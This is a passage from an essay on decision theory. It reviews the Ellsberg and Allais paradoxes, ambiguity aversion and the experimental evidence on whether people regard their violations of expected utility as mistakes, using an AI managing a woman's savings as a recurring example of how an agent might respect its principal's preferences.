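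The most telling comparison in Aydogan and colleagues' study used a deck that was either all red or all black. When each possibility had a known probability of one half, neither the actuaries nor the students marked the bet down noticeably. When the probabilities were unknown, the actuaries marked it down by 12 percent and the students by 13. Subjects chose the winning colour themselves, so there was hardly any arithmetic to get wrong. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that Ellsberg's choices are caused mainly by how people treat unknown probabilities, and that complexity adds to the effect among the students. If an AI treated the aversion of someone like the actuaries as a calculation error and corrected it, it would be overriding how that person treats unknown probabilities.

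### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa, who disliked seeing one zero differ from another, also objected to Ellsberg in 1961. His argument uses a fair coin. Suppose the woman can choose between two plans, and the coin determines which bet she holds:

| Ball drawn | Red on heads, "black or yellow" on tails | Black on heads, "red or yellow" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red | wins on heads | wins on tails |
| Black | wins on tails | wins on heads |
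| Yellow | wins on tails | wins on tails |

Whatever ball she draws, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both plans therefore give her a one-half chance of winning, and she has no reason to prefer either, even though it seems that she should prefer the left-hand plan because it gives her the bet she prefers whether the coin lands heads or tails.

A defender of maxmin can agree that both plans are worth one half. By themselves, black and "red or yellow" were worth 0 and 1/3, but the urn that is bad for one is good for the other, so choosing between them by coin flip removes the risk of having the wrong urn. Red and "black or yellow" had no such risk. The defender therefore denies that a plan that is better on both heads and tails must be better overall. That inference is the independence axiom applied to bets with unknown odds, which maxmin was designed to do without.

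However, the coin protects her only until she sees how it lands. If it lands heads, the right-hand plan leaves her with a bet on black, which she values at nothing, and she will wish she could toss again. An AI could toss the coin privately and place the bet for her, but only if somebody offers both sides of the bet on equal terms. Someone who doesn't know whether a new company will survive can seldom bet on its failure as cheaply as on its success.

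*Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) describes how the dispute continued. Raiffa reported that people who had violated the axioms stopped doing so when he showed them another way to look at the problem. Ellsberg answered that Raiffa's version left out significant information. The economist William Fellner found that many very intelligent people kept their preference after hearing both sides.

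### What Savage thought of it

Savage had publicly called his own Allais choice an error. Ellsberg tested him in February 1958 and later listed him among those who deliberately violated the axioms. Zappia found no denial in Savage's publications or letters. When the statistician Bruno de Finetti asked about the matter in 1962, Savage replied that Ellsberg was "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject but might have "a grain of truth".

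Savage was harder on Ellsberg in a letter to Fellner, writing that the new ideas did not advance a theory of how people *ought* to choose. A year later he admitted to Fellner that his own assumptions were unsatisfactory and that he used more accurate ones in practice, but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on them. Zappia infers that Savage might have accepted a rival theory that came with proper axioms. That is plausible, but few of the letters survive. Savage died in 1971, long before Schmeidler supplied such axioms.

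In the correspondence, Savage also makes a good objection to replacing one probability with a range. The statistician Cedric Smith had proposed inferring upper and lower probabilities from a person's bets. Someone who will bet at 2 to 1 on sun against rain, and at 1 to 4 on rain against sun, thinks sun is between two and four times as probable as rain. Savage complained that such bounds "at least double the vagueness", presumably because a person who cannot name one exact probability must now name two. An AI that asks the woman for her set C would face the same problem.

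### Turning down free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009) that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs influence a decision. They also questioned whether the sets and weights in these theories should be called "beliefs".

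Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* works through one of their examples. In a version with Ellsberg's urn, the woman gets 100 dollars if the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, her payoff depends on a bet on red or black. She can place the bet now or after she is told whether the ball is yellow.

If she bets now, she picks black, since "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. If she waits and hears that the ball is not yellow, she updates every distribution in her set. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so she switches to red. Waiting therefore gives her "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3 at the start, so she will refuse the free information.

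She can avoid the switch by sticking to her original plan, but then her bet after hearing that the ball is not yellow can depend on a sunk cost. Suppose her utility is linear in dollars, and a yellow ball pays 100 dollars only if she first pays 30. Her best plan is to pay and then bet on black if the ball isn't yellow, which is worth at least 66.67 − 30 = 36.67 dollars. If the fee were 40 dollars, she would keep her money and bet on red, which is worth 33.33 dollars.

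Siniscalchi accepts both results but disputes what they show. The woman who refuses to wait dislikes losing the power to hold herself to black, not the information itself. If she could commit to a plan in advance, information could never hurt her, because she could commit to ignoring it. To show that it can help her, Siniscalchi changes the example so that her only bets are "red or yellow" and black alone. Without information, her best option is worth 1/3. With information and commitment, she can plan to bet on black unless she hears "yellow", which is worth 2/3. Without commitment, she would again switch to red, and the information would gain her nothing.

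In his view, someone whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle must either abandon some of her plans or let what can no longer happen affect her choices, and no rule of rationality forbids this if she is still content after thinking it over. He regards an attitude to ambiguity as a taste, like an attitude to risk. This defends her against the charge of incoherence, but it assumes that she is content. An AI could hold her to her plan by placing the bet on black whatever she later asked for, but she would then watch it disregard what she wants at that point.

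### When the AI knows more than she does

Suppose the AI has counted the balls and found 35 black and 25 yellow. The woman doesn't know this and would bet on red. The AI should bet on black, which has a 35 in 90 chance of winning, compared with 30 in 90 for red. This fits her attitude to risk, because she too prefers a known 35 in 90 chance to a known 30 in 90 chance. She was cautious only because she didn't know the odds, and the AI does. Patients likewise expect a doctor to use what is known about a drug's success rate, even if they have never looked it up themselves.

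Usually the AI will have only partial information. Suppose its evidence leaves two possibilities, 24 black balls or 48, which it considers equally likely. The table gives the known chance of winning that would be as good as the bet on black. The bet on red is always worth 0.33.

| Rule | With her information (0 or 60 black) | With the AI's information (24 or 48 black) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.33, no preference | 0.40, bet on black |
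| Smooth model, φ the square root | 0.17, bet on red | 0.39, bet on black |
| Maxmin | 0, bet on red | 0.27, bet on red |

Under the smooth model, the AI's knowledge removes most of the penalty, and her aversion no longer changes the choice. Under maxmin, her aversion still changes the choice, and will until the AI can rule out the urn with 24 black balls. If the AI reports only its average of 0.40, the calculation leaves out the ambiguity even though the AI is still unsure. To respect her aversion, the AI also has to keep track of the range.

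She may not believe the AI's figures. De Finetti and Savage described someone torn between her own probability and those of experts she respects, and compared her to a group whose members disagree. An AI's estimate puts her in that position. If she hired the AI partly for its knowledge, her own ignorance about the urn should not limit what it does for her. If she asked it only to carry out her decisions, it should tell her what it has found and let her revise them. The AI knows less than she does about some matters, such as whether her employer is about to cut jobs, and it should ask her before it treats those odds as unknown.

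Her caution may also be a response to what others know. A stranger who offers her a bet may know more about it than she does, which is a good reason to decline. Halevy reports that Fox and Tversky found people valued bets with known and unknown odds about equally when they did not compare them, and found a bet less attractive when somebody better informed was present. Chow and Sarin found that people ranked bets on odds nobody could know between bets on known odds and bets on odds that someone else knew but they did not. So part of the reluctance seems to concern what other people know, and an informed AI working for her ought to relieve that part, but some reluctance remains even when nobody could exploit her.

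Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp suggested that people apply a rule that makes sense when they face the same unknown odds repeatedly. Suppose someone draws twice from an urn, with replacement, and wins a prize each time the ball is red. If the urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, she has a 25 percent chance of winning twice and a 25 percent chance of winning nothing. If the urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, both chances are 50 percent. Her average winnings are the same but the spread is wider, so anyone averse to risk in the ordinary way will prefer the urn with equal numbers.

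An AI that manages savings is often in that situation, because it may base hundreds of investments on one estimate, and an error in that estimate would hurt them all. Expected utility already accounts for this if the AI calculates the utility of her total wealth instead of judging each investment separately. If it then applied a φ estimated from her past caution, it could penalize the same risk twice. To find out how much of her caution is a taste, it could ask her about a single small bet whose odds nobody, including the AI, could ever learn.

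## Is the Allais pattern a stable preference?

The theories of risk and ambiguity treat the Allais and Ellsberg choices as facts about a person and describe attitudes that would produce them. But in most Allais experiments, people made each choice only once. If the woman would choose differently on another day, or if slightly different prizes would reverse her pattern, an AI that reproduces it may be copying an accident of the day or the prizes rather than a stable preference.

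### What 224 experiments found

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments on the common consequence effect and concluded that it was "fragile". A companion survey, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), covered 143 experiments with 14,909 pairs of choices.

| | Usual effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
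|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 38 (47%) | 27 (33%) | 16 (20%) |
| Common ratio | 85 (59%) | 43 (30%) | 15 (10%) |

In the first choice of either problem, call the safer option A and the bolder one B. In the second choice, call the safer option C and the bolder one D. For the woman's savings, A is the certain 3,000 dollars and D is the 20 percent chance of 4,000. The usual effect is that more people choose A and D than B and C, and the reverse effect is the opposite.

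Both effects are more likely when the two prizes are close together, when the sums are large but hypothetical, and when the experimenter states plain probabilities instead of describing a lottery in stages. In the common ratio experiments, plain probabilities raised the chance that a participant chose A and D by about 21 percentage points. Each cut of 0.1 in the factor that scales down the chances added another 5 points. Allais's version used a factor of one hundredth. The first choice was between 100 million francs for certain and a 98 percent chance of 500 million, and the second was between a 1 percent chance of 100 million and a 0.98 percent chance of 500 million. When the money was real, larger prizes made the pattern rarer.

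The common consequence effect tends to reverse when the riskier option shifts probability evenly from the middle prize to the best and worst outcomes. Allais shifted it very unevenly, moving 10 percentage points to the 5 million prize and only 1 to nothing. The effect also depends heavily on the stakes. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment with hypothetical millions in which 44 percent of people chose A and D and 7 percent chose B and C, while a pilot with small real payments produced almost no violations. In a later laboratory experiment with small sums, only 4 of 79 students violated expected utility in either direction when the money was hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when it was real.

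Researchers have also reused the same few problems. McGranaghan and colleagues calculate that a third of the common ratio experiments used the probabilities from Kahneman and Tversky's savings-sized problem, and that two fifths of the common consequence experiments used Allais's. At those probabilities, the share choosing A and D exceeded the share choosing B and C by 30 percentage points in the common ratio problem and 17 in the common consequence problem. At all other probabilities, the gap averaged 19 points in the common ratio problem and −3 in the common consequence problem.

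Both surveys left out experiments in which the worst outcome was better than nothing. That may matter, because Stecher and coauthors (2020) found that people dislike receiving nothing, but found little or no evidence that they value certainty for its own sake. Savings rarely carry a real chance of falling to nothing, so a woman who chooses A and D in the laboratory might not show the same pattern when her AI rebalances a portfolio. Repetition also weakens the pattern. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies with 2,391 participants, in which common-ratio effects shrank but did not disappear when people expected to play a gamble many times.

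### How error can imitate a preference

Even a strong common ratio effect need not come from anyone's preferences. If someone follows expected utility and their utility is again the square root of the dollar amount, A is better than B by 4.2 (54.8 against 50.6). In the second pair, all the chances are a quarter as large, so C is better by only about 1.

Now suppose she compares options imperfectly. Each time, she misjudges the difference by some amount between −5 and 5, with every amount equally likely. She takes B by mistake only if her error is below −4.2, which happens 8 percent of the time, but she takes D by mistake whenever it is below about −1, which happens 40 percent of the time. If the two errors are independent, she chooses as follows:

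| | Takes C | Takes D |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 55% | 36% |
| Takes B | 5% | 3% |

A group of such people would choose A and D seven times as often as B and C, even though they all prefer A and C.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, doubt that this model of error is right, partly because under it a person would sometimes choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. In their alternative, her utility function varies between occasions, but each choice follows expected utility exactly. On any day when she would take A she would also take C, so over many days she takes A and C equally often. If people err this way, any real gap between the two frequencies refutes expected utility. However, the 2026 data from McGranaghan and colleagues fit the first model better on this point, because error affected the scaled-down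 choice more than the choice with a certain sum.

The common consequence effect is harder to explain as error. A and B differ in expected utility by as much as C and D do, so errors of a fixed typical size distort both choices equally. But their typical size may vary. McGranaghan and colleagues found that people chose more erratically in the common consequence problem when one option was certain and the other had three possible outcomes.

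### Valuations, majorities and response times

Asking for valuations instead of choices seemed to avoid the problem. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 participants how much the safer option would have to pay to be as good as the riskier one. Someone with square-root utility should answer 2,560 dollars in both pairs. Errors would push some answers up and others down, and might cancel out. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic tendency towards a common ratio preference, and they used the same participants' choices to show how noise could create the common ratio effect without one.

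Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that errors in valuations need not cancel. Suppose the square-root person misjudges utility by 5 units, up or down with equal probability. In the first pair she answers 3,091 or 2,079 dollars, which averages 2,585. In the second pair the safer option pays only a quarter of the time, so its prize must change by 20 units of utility to offset an error of 5. She therefore answers 4,984 or 936, which averages 2,960. The errors alone make the two averages differ by 375 dollars.

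That bias would favour finding a common ratio effect, so it cannot explain why the 2024 study found none. But if her errors in the second pair were less than a quarter as large as in the first, the bias would run the other way and could hide a real effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that when the chance of winning in B is above one half, any two average valuations are compatible with expected utility, given suitable errors and enough curvature in her utility. Counting how many people give the higher answer in each pair, instead of averaging the answers, avoids the problem with curvature. This method still requires the errors to be symmetric and not to depend on one another in certain ways.

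Their own test uses choices again and checks only whether the majority changes sides. The square-root person passes because she chooses both A and C more than half the time (92 and 60 percent). Of the 143 surveyed experiments, 41 percent show majorities for A and D, and 7 percent show the reverse. In the 2024 data, each pattern appears in 10 percent of the experiments.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower figure partly to the choice of problems. They simulated the choices of one prospect theory maximizer across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and only 383, about a tenth, produced the usual reversal. In the rest, one option in each pair was so much better that distorted probability weights didn't change the choice. This explains why the usual effect was rare in 2024, but not why its reverse was just as common, since the simulated person never reversed in that direction.

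The majority test also works better for one person than for a crowd. Suppose 60 people are like the square-root person, and 40 bolder people value B 12 units more than A. Everyone follows expected utility, with the same errors as before. The bolder people always take B, and in the second pair they take D 80 percent of the time. In the whole crowd, 55 percent take A and 56 percent take D, so the majority choice reverses between the pairs although nobody's underlying preference does.

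Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a standard lenient enough to accept the choices of all such crowds would accept nearly any choices. In 10,000 simulations of a person who strongly violates expected utility, the lenient standard detected the violation 3 times and the majority test detected it 9,727 times. They are right that the lenient standard is weak, but the majority choices in a mixed crowd may still reflect nobody's preference.

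Asking the same person many times avoids this. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. Every student gave inconsistent answers to at least one question. Response times help because people decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close.

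Suppose a student takes the certain sum in 8 of 11 trials. The researchers count how often she had chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the certain sum is never behind at any time limit, and is ahead at some, then she prefers it under any utility function and any pattern of error in a very broad class that could have produced her data. If her three fastest choices were all for the gamble, the test gives no verdict. It gave one in 89 percent of cases. Among students with a verdict for both pairs, these shares preferred the bolder option:

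| Problem | When the safer option was certain | When neither option was certain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, first set | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, second set | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, third set | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, first set | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, second set | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence, third set | 34% | 53% |

In the first common ratio set, at least 52 percent of these students must have preferred both A and D, because the share preferring the bolder option could not otherwise have risen so far. This is the best evidence that some people have a preference for an AI to respect. The common consequence effect is smaller and missing from one set. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the older experiments could not rule out error, and think asymmetric errors in the valuations may be why the 2024 study found nothing. But all 11 repetitions took place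 within an hour, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student would have the same preference a year later.

### Away from the classic numbers

The clearest of these results come from problems much like the classic ones. For their 2026 study, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 people online. They varied the chance of winning in B from 30 to 90 percent, and the factor that scales down the chances in the second pair from 0.1 to 0.8. They also offered a mixture of A and B in all 20 combinations, which let them use three questions to measure both Allais effects and people's attitude to mixtures.

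In one combination, B has a 50 percent chance of winning and the factor is 0.2. Participants said how large the prize must be for the two options to be equally good. The last column gives the answers that prospect theory implies with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates.

| Options | Average answer | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 15 dollars for certain, or a 50% chance of the prize | 38 dollars | 40 dollars |
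| 15 dollars for certain, or a 10% chance of the prize and an 80% chance of 15 dollars | 29 dollars | 43 dollars |
| a 20% chance of 15 dollars, or a 10% chance of the prize | 33 dollars | 22 dollars |

Someone who follows expected utility gives the same answer all three times. A lower answer shows more willingness to take the risk. People asked for 38 dollars in the top row and 33 in the bottom row, which is the usual common ratio effect. But they asked for only 29 in the middle row, so they were more willing to take the risk when they could have had a certain sum than they were in the bottom row. This reverses the common consequence effect. They also liked the mixture, since they wanted a prize well above the fair 30 dollars to give up the certain 15 for the whole gamble, but would accept a one-fifth share of the gamble at roughly fair odds.

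Near the classic numbers, McGranaghan and colleagues found both usual Allais effects and little liking for mixtures. Away from those numbers, the common ratio effect faded as the scaling factor rose and was gone by 0.5. The common consequence effect was slightly positive when B's chance of winning was high and strongly reversed when it was low. Participants liked mixtures more as either the scaling factor or B's chance of winning fell. Their later choices between options followed the same patterns, so the results do not depend on valuations alone.

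The results also help to explain the findings of the 2024 study, which used factors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. It did not test 0.1, the factor at which the 2026 study found the strongest common ratio effect.

These averages describe few people well. Each of the three effects can be positive, zero or negative, which makes 27 possible patterns. The most frequent pattern, shown in the table, combines a usual common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, but it accounted for only 14.6 percent of observations. Only 21 percent showed both of the usual Allais effects, rising to 29 percent when the choices used numbers close to the classic ones.

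Some of this variety is error. McGranaghan and colleagues asked certain questions twice, which let them estimate how much of the variety reflected lasting differences between people. Averaged over all 20 combinations, lasting differences accounted for 61 percent of the variation in valuations for the top row's question, 58 percent for the middle row's and 48 percent for the bottom row's. They accounted for only 25 to 31 percent of the variation in the effects themselves, because each effect is the difference between two valuations. Subtracting one valuation from the other removes much of what they have in common but combines their errors.

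### Why the leading theories do not fit

The common ratio effect must equal the liking for mixtures plus the common consequence effect. In the table, these are 38 − 33 = 5 dollars, 38 − 29 = 9 dollars and 29 − 33 = −4 dollars. Gul's disappointment aversion, weighted utility and cautious expected utility make people indifferent to mixtures, so under these theories the two Allais effects must be equal. Bell's theory of disappointment makes people dislike mixtures, so the common consequence effect must be larger than the common ratio effect. A positive common ratio effect can occur with a reversed common consequence effect only if people like mixtures strongly enough to outweigh the reversal.

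Prospect theory allows people to like mixtures at some probabilities, but in its standard form it cannot produce the pattern in the table. Its weighting function is steep near certainty, so when the chance of winning something falls from 100 to 90 percent, the weight falls by 0.29. The theory therefore predicts that people will want a very large prize, 43 dollars, before they accept the mixture. McGranaghan and colleagues tried a much more flexible weighting function that could jump at impossibility and certainty, but it still fitted substantially worse than their own model.

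In their model, a person adds something to a lottery's expected utility:

(chance of winning anything) × (expected value of the winnings on a second scale).

The mixture offers a better chance of winning something than B and larger possible winnings than A, so it can be better than both. Without error, 13 of the 27 patterns are possible. The model allows seven of these, which cover an estimated 81 percent of preferences. But McGranaghan and colleagues built the model after seeing the results, and it can reproduce some earlier common ratio findings only if utility rises faster as the money grows. It also gives the woman two scales for money instead of one. To estimate the second, they had to assume that the first was the number of dollars.

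### Learning one person's attitude

An AI that applied the 1992 weighting function to everyone would often choose against its principal's wishes. In the middle row of the table, it would refuse the mixture at any prize between 29 and 43 dollars, although the average participant would accept. In the bottom row, it would take the long shot at any prize between 22 and 33 dollars, although the average participant would decline. A function fitted to the averages would suit the average participant better, but most people do not share even the average pattern of signs.

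The AI also can't count on learning her attitude by watching her choices. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, prove that if experimenters draw prizes at random from a continuous range, the resulting choices will fit expected utility with probability one, whatever people choose. The same prizes hardly ever recur, so some utility function, however jagged, always fits. In a large public dataset built this way, they found no violations. When they also required utility to rise with money, 414 of the 2,035 participants whose questions could have exposed a violation did violate the theory. The sums in her ordinary financial decisions rarely repeat either, so her records could fit expected utility even if she would take A and D.

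Data from many people can suggest what to ask her. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) trained a neural network on the same public dataset and searched its predictions for violations of expected utility. They found the known Allais patterns and several new ones. In a new experiment, participants showed the new patterns about as often as people show the known ones. Lim and Strzalecki object that a model cannot distinguish expected utility from rival theories if its training data cannot. The network had to generalize from the problems in its training data to Allais-type problems, so the evidence came from the new experiment. The network also predicts what share of people will choose an option, not what the woman will choose.

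The AI has to ask her specially designed questions more than once to find out about her. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that 31 percent of the variation in a measured common ratio effect is real. If that is right and her errors are independent, the AI would need to ask each of the two questions about nine times before 80 percent of the variation in its average was real. It would then know about only one effect at one pair of probabilities.

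## Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

An AI that has asked the woman enough questions to be sure she prefers both A and D may still not know whether she stands by that combination. Savage withdrew his preference for D after he rearranged the problem. To test whether other people would also change their minds, experimenters can point out the conflict and let them choose again.

### Hearing the other side's argument

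In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais-type problems, showed them written arguments against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common pattern. The group was small and the choices were hypothetical, so Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 volunteers at a German university, who could earn real money from their choices.

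The payoffs depended on a draw from a hundred tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person took. By Savage's principle, those tickets should make no difference to the choice. People who had violated the principle then read Savage's argument for it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's reasons for violating it. The share of people who violated the principle was about 41 percent both before and after the reading. At first, violations in Allais's direction were about as common as violations in the opposite direction. Afterwards, 50 people violated it in Allais's direction and 11 in the opposite one.

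Savage's argument was more persuasive than Allais's. Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it violated it after reading Allais's. The share of violators stayed level only because more people had obeyed the principle at the start and so read Allais's argument. Of those who started with the woman's pattern, 17 kept it and 16 became consistent.

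Each person read only the argument against their own choices. An AI that explained only the case for consistency would have a good chance of talking the woman out of her pattern of choices, and one that explained only Allais's reasons might talk a consistent client into it. Neither change would show what the client would choose after hearing both arguments.

### Endorsing a rule before choosing

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted to confront people with their own principles instead of an experimenter's argument. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to 30 dollars. The independence axiom was presented as this rule: if you choose blue over orange, we will choose a mixture of blue and green over the same mixture of orange and green. For each rule, people decided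 whether to have the rule determine their choice or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their earnings.

The rules included six axioms and their opposites. Under the opposite of independence, someone who had chosen blue would get the mixture containing orange. This rule had no appeal as a principle, and Nielsen and Rehbeck included it to see how many people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. In the laboratory, 83 percent accepted independence and 14 percent accepted its opposite.

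People then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because earlier participants had violated the axioms on them. Of those who had accepted independence, 75 percent violated it at least once. Finally, they saw the rule beside the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which covered only independence and its opposite. People dealt with the conflicts as follows:

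| Rule they had accepted and violated | Changed their choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory (96 violations) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory (29 violations) | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online (471 violations) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online (216 violations) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

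Across all six axioms, people in the laboratory changed their choices in 47 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is much weaker for independence. People online were exactly as willing to change their choices to fit a senseless rule as to fit that axiom. Many of the changes may therefore show only that people tend to follow a rule they have accepted.

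More reflective people did not side with Savage either. The online participants took a test that measures whether someone checks an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 percent of conflicts with independence and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the axiom in 30 percent, and these two rates are too close to count as different. If thinking harder led people to obey the axiom, one would expect the above-average scorers to favor it more than the below-average scorers did.

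One participant switched every choice that broke the rule to the one the rule would pick, explaining that these had been the hardest choices to make. Such a person may be using the rule to settle questions on which she had no firm preference. An AI could reasonably use it for her in the same way, but it would be filling a gap in her preferences instead of uncovering a mistake.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They confirmed that people preferred each of the six axioms to its opposite. But people were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of *irrelevant alternatives*. The independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom, requires someone who picks one lottery out of three to still pick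 it after one of the others is withdrawn. Bayle and colleagues then tested this condition alone in a new experiment with 451 people. Participants removed 21 percent of their violations of it by changing their choices, against 7 percent for its opposite. The new experiment therefore supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's method but provides no new evidence about Allais's choices.

Bayle and colleagues interpret the result for independence as a sign that people reject the axiom. They also suggest that people may not recognize their violations, because mixtures are hard to think about. These are rival explanations, since someone who cannot see that her choices conflict with a rule has not rejected it. The second seems at least as likely, because most people had wanted the rule, and the experiment presented each mixture as a single list of prizes and probabilities, which hides that it is a mixture.

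### Smaller steps and larger sums

If the independence axiom is hard to apply, it can be split into simpler conditions. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, split it into six. One was that a two-stage lottery should be as good as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about how much they could spend each year in retirement, using only probabilities of 25 and 50 percent. When two answers conflicted, the students saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense for the two choices to match or differ. Those who thought the choices should match could then change either or both.

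About half of the pairs that students reconsidered were already consistent, which tested whether they would change answers merely because someone had asked. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 percent of inconsistent pairs and 1.9 percent of consistent ones. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible. The low revision rate for consistent pairs rules out the explanation that students changed answers merely because they were asked, but some may still have wanted to look consistent once they saw two conflicting answers side by side.

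Inconsistencies did not become rarer for one of the six conditions, namely that what might have happened instead should not affect a choice. Benjamin and colleagues connect this condition with anticipated regret. So these students gave up inconsistencies that came from the wording of a problem but kept those that involved what they might otherwise have had. This fits the view that the woman's two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes for her.

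The revisions did not systematically make the students more cautious or bolder. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the students' attitude to risk was close to a logarithmic utility function, under which an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 a year is worth about $70,700 a year for certain. The estimate pools the students and assumes expected utility, so some could have become more cautious while others became bolder. Methods of correction can make the same person cautious in both of Allais's problems or bold in both, and the students' revisions give an AI no standard adjustment to apply to someone who has not reconsidered.

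### Why a later experiment found intention instead

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and got nearly the opposite result. Their main experiment, in Bonn, had 237 participants and covered four axioms. The axiom closest to Allais's problem is branch independence, which requires that replacing a payoff that two lotteries share not change the choice between them. Choosing A and D violates this axiom.

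A violation counted as a mistake if the person finally accepted the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she finally declined the axiom and still violated it. By this definition, about 70 percent of the violations that could be classified were intentional. For branch independence, the figure was 91 percent (58 of 64 people).

One of their problems shows how much the label "intentional" can cover:

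| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | nothing | 30 euros | 9 euros | nothing |
| Second lottery | 9 euros | 9 euros | nothing | 30 euros |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of 30 euros, but the first offers a 42 percent chance of 9 euros and the second only 38 percent. The first is better by the principle of dominance, which even Allais accepted. Someone who takes it may still regret it, because in the last column it pays nothing and the other lottery pays 30 euros. In problems like this, 52 percent of participants chose the worse lottery at least once. Herweg and colleagues judged 45 percent of the violations of dominance they could classify to be intentional. But when they gave another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, nobody chose the worse one.

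That third format matched Nielsen and Rehbeck's, so Herweg and colleagues could check whether the display explained the disagreement. The format affected how often people violated the axioms, but it did not explain the disagreement, because 87 percent of the classifiable violations of branch independence were still intentional.

The choice of whom to count mattered much more. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked only people who had first accepted the axiom to reconsider, so their figures exclude anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For branch independence it fell from 91 to 63 percent, a majority made up of too few people to be statistically reliable.

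They also left out the senseless opposite rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. Only 40 percent of their participants initially accepted branch independence, compared with 82 percent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let people review all their choices about an axiom together, including those that obeyed it. Because they made these changes at once, nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

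Both experiments assume that people who accept a rule believe in it and that people who decline it don't, and both inferences are doubtful. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule may still decline to have it applied to her choices, because she expects to follow it anyway or likes to choose for herself. In about 71 percent of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person declined the rule at the start and again at the end. Some of these people may have had Allais's reasons, and others may have wanted to choose without help. The remaining 29 percent are better evidence of intention, because those people accepted the rule and dropped it after seeing what it required.

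### Making the same choices without risk

Another approach is to test whether people make the same odd choices when no risk is involved, rather than ask them what they think of axioms. If they do, their attitude to risk cannot be the cause. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea gave people ordinary lotteries and risk-free copies that looked the same on the screen. A lottery might pay $100 on ten tickets out of a hundred and nothing on the rest. Its copy would pay the average of all hundred tickets, which is $10.

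The copy has a correct value, and anyone who values it at 15 dollars has made an error. Oprea found that people's errors about the copies followed the patterns prospect theory describes for real lotteries. He concluded that we can probably learn little about what is good for people from theories built to explain those patterns. If he is right, the woman's probability weights reflect difficulty with the problem, and an AI has no reason to adopt them.

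In a 2025 comment, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued that many participants had misunderstood the copies. The prospect-theory patterns came disproportionately from people who had made mistakes in a quiz about the instructions. Someone who thinks a copy is a lottery will naturally apply her attitude to risk to it. Oprea replied that the people who made mistakes in the quiz were inattentive, and that inattentive people take the same shortcuts with and without risk. He added that people's answers improved as they went through the quiz, so the feedback must have cleared up the confusion.

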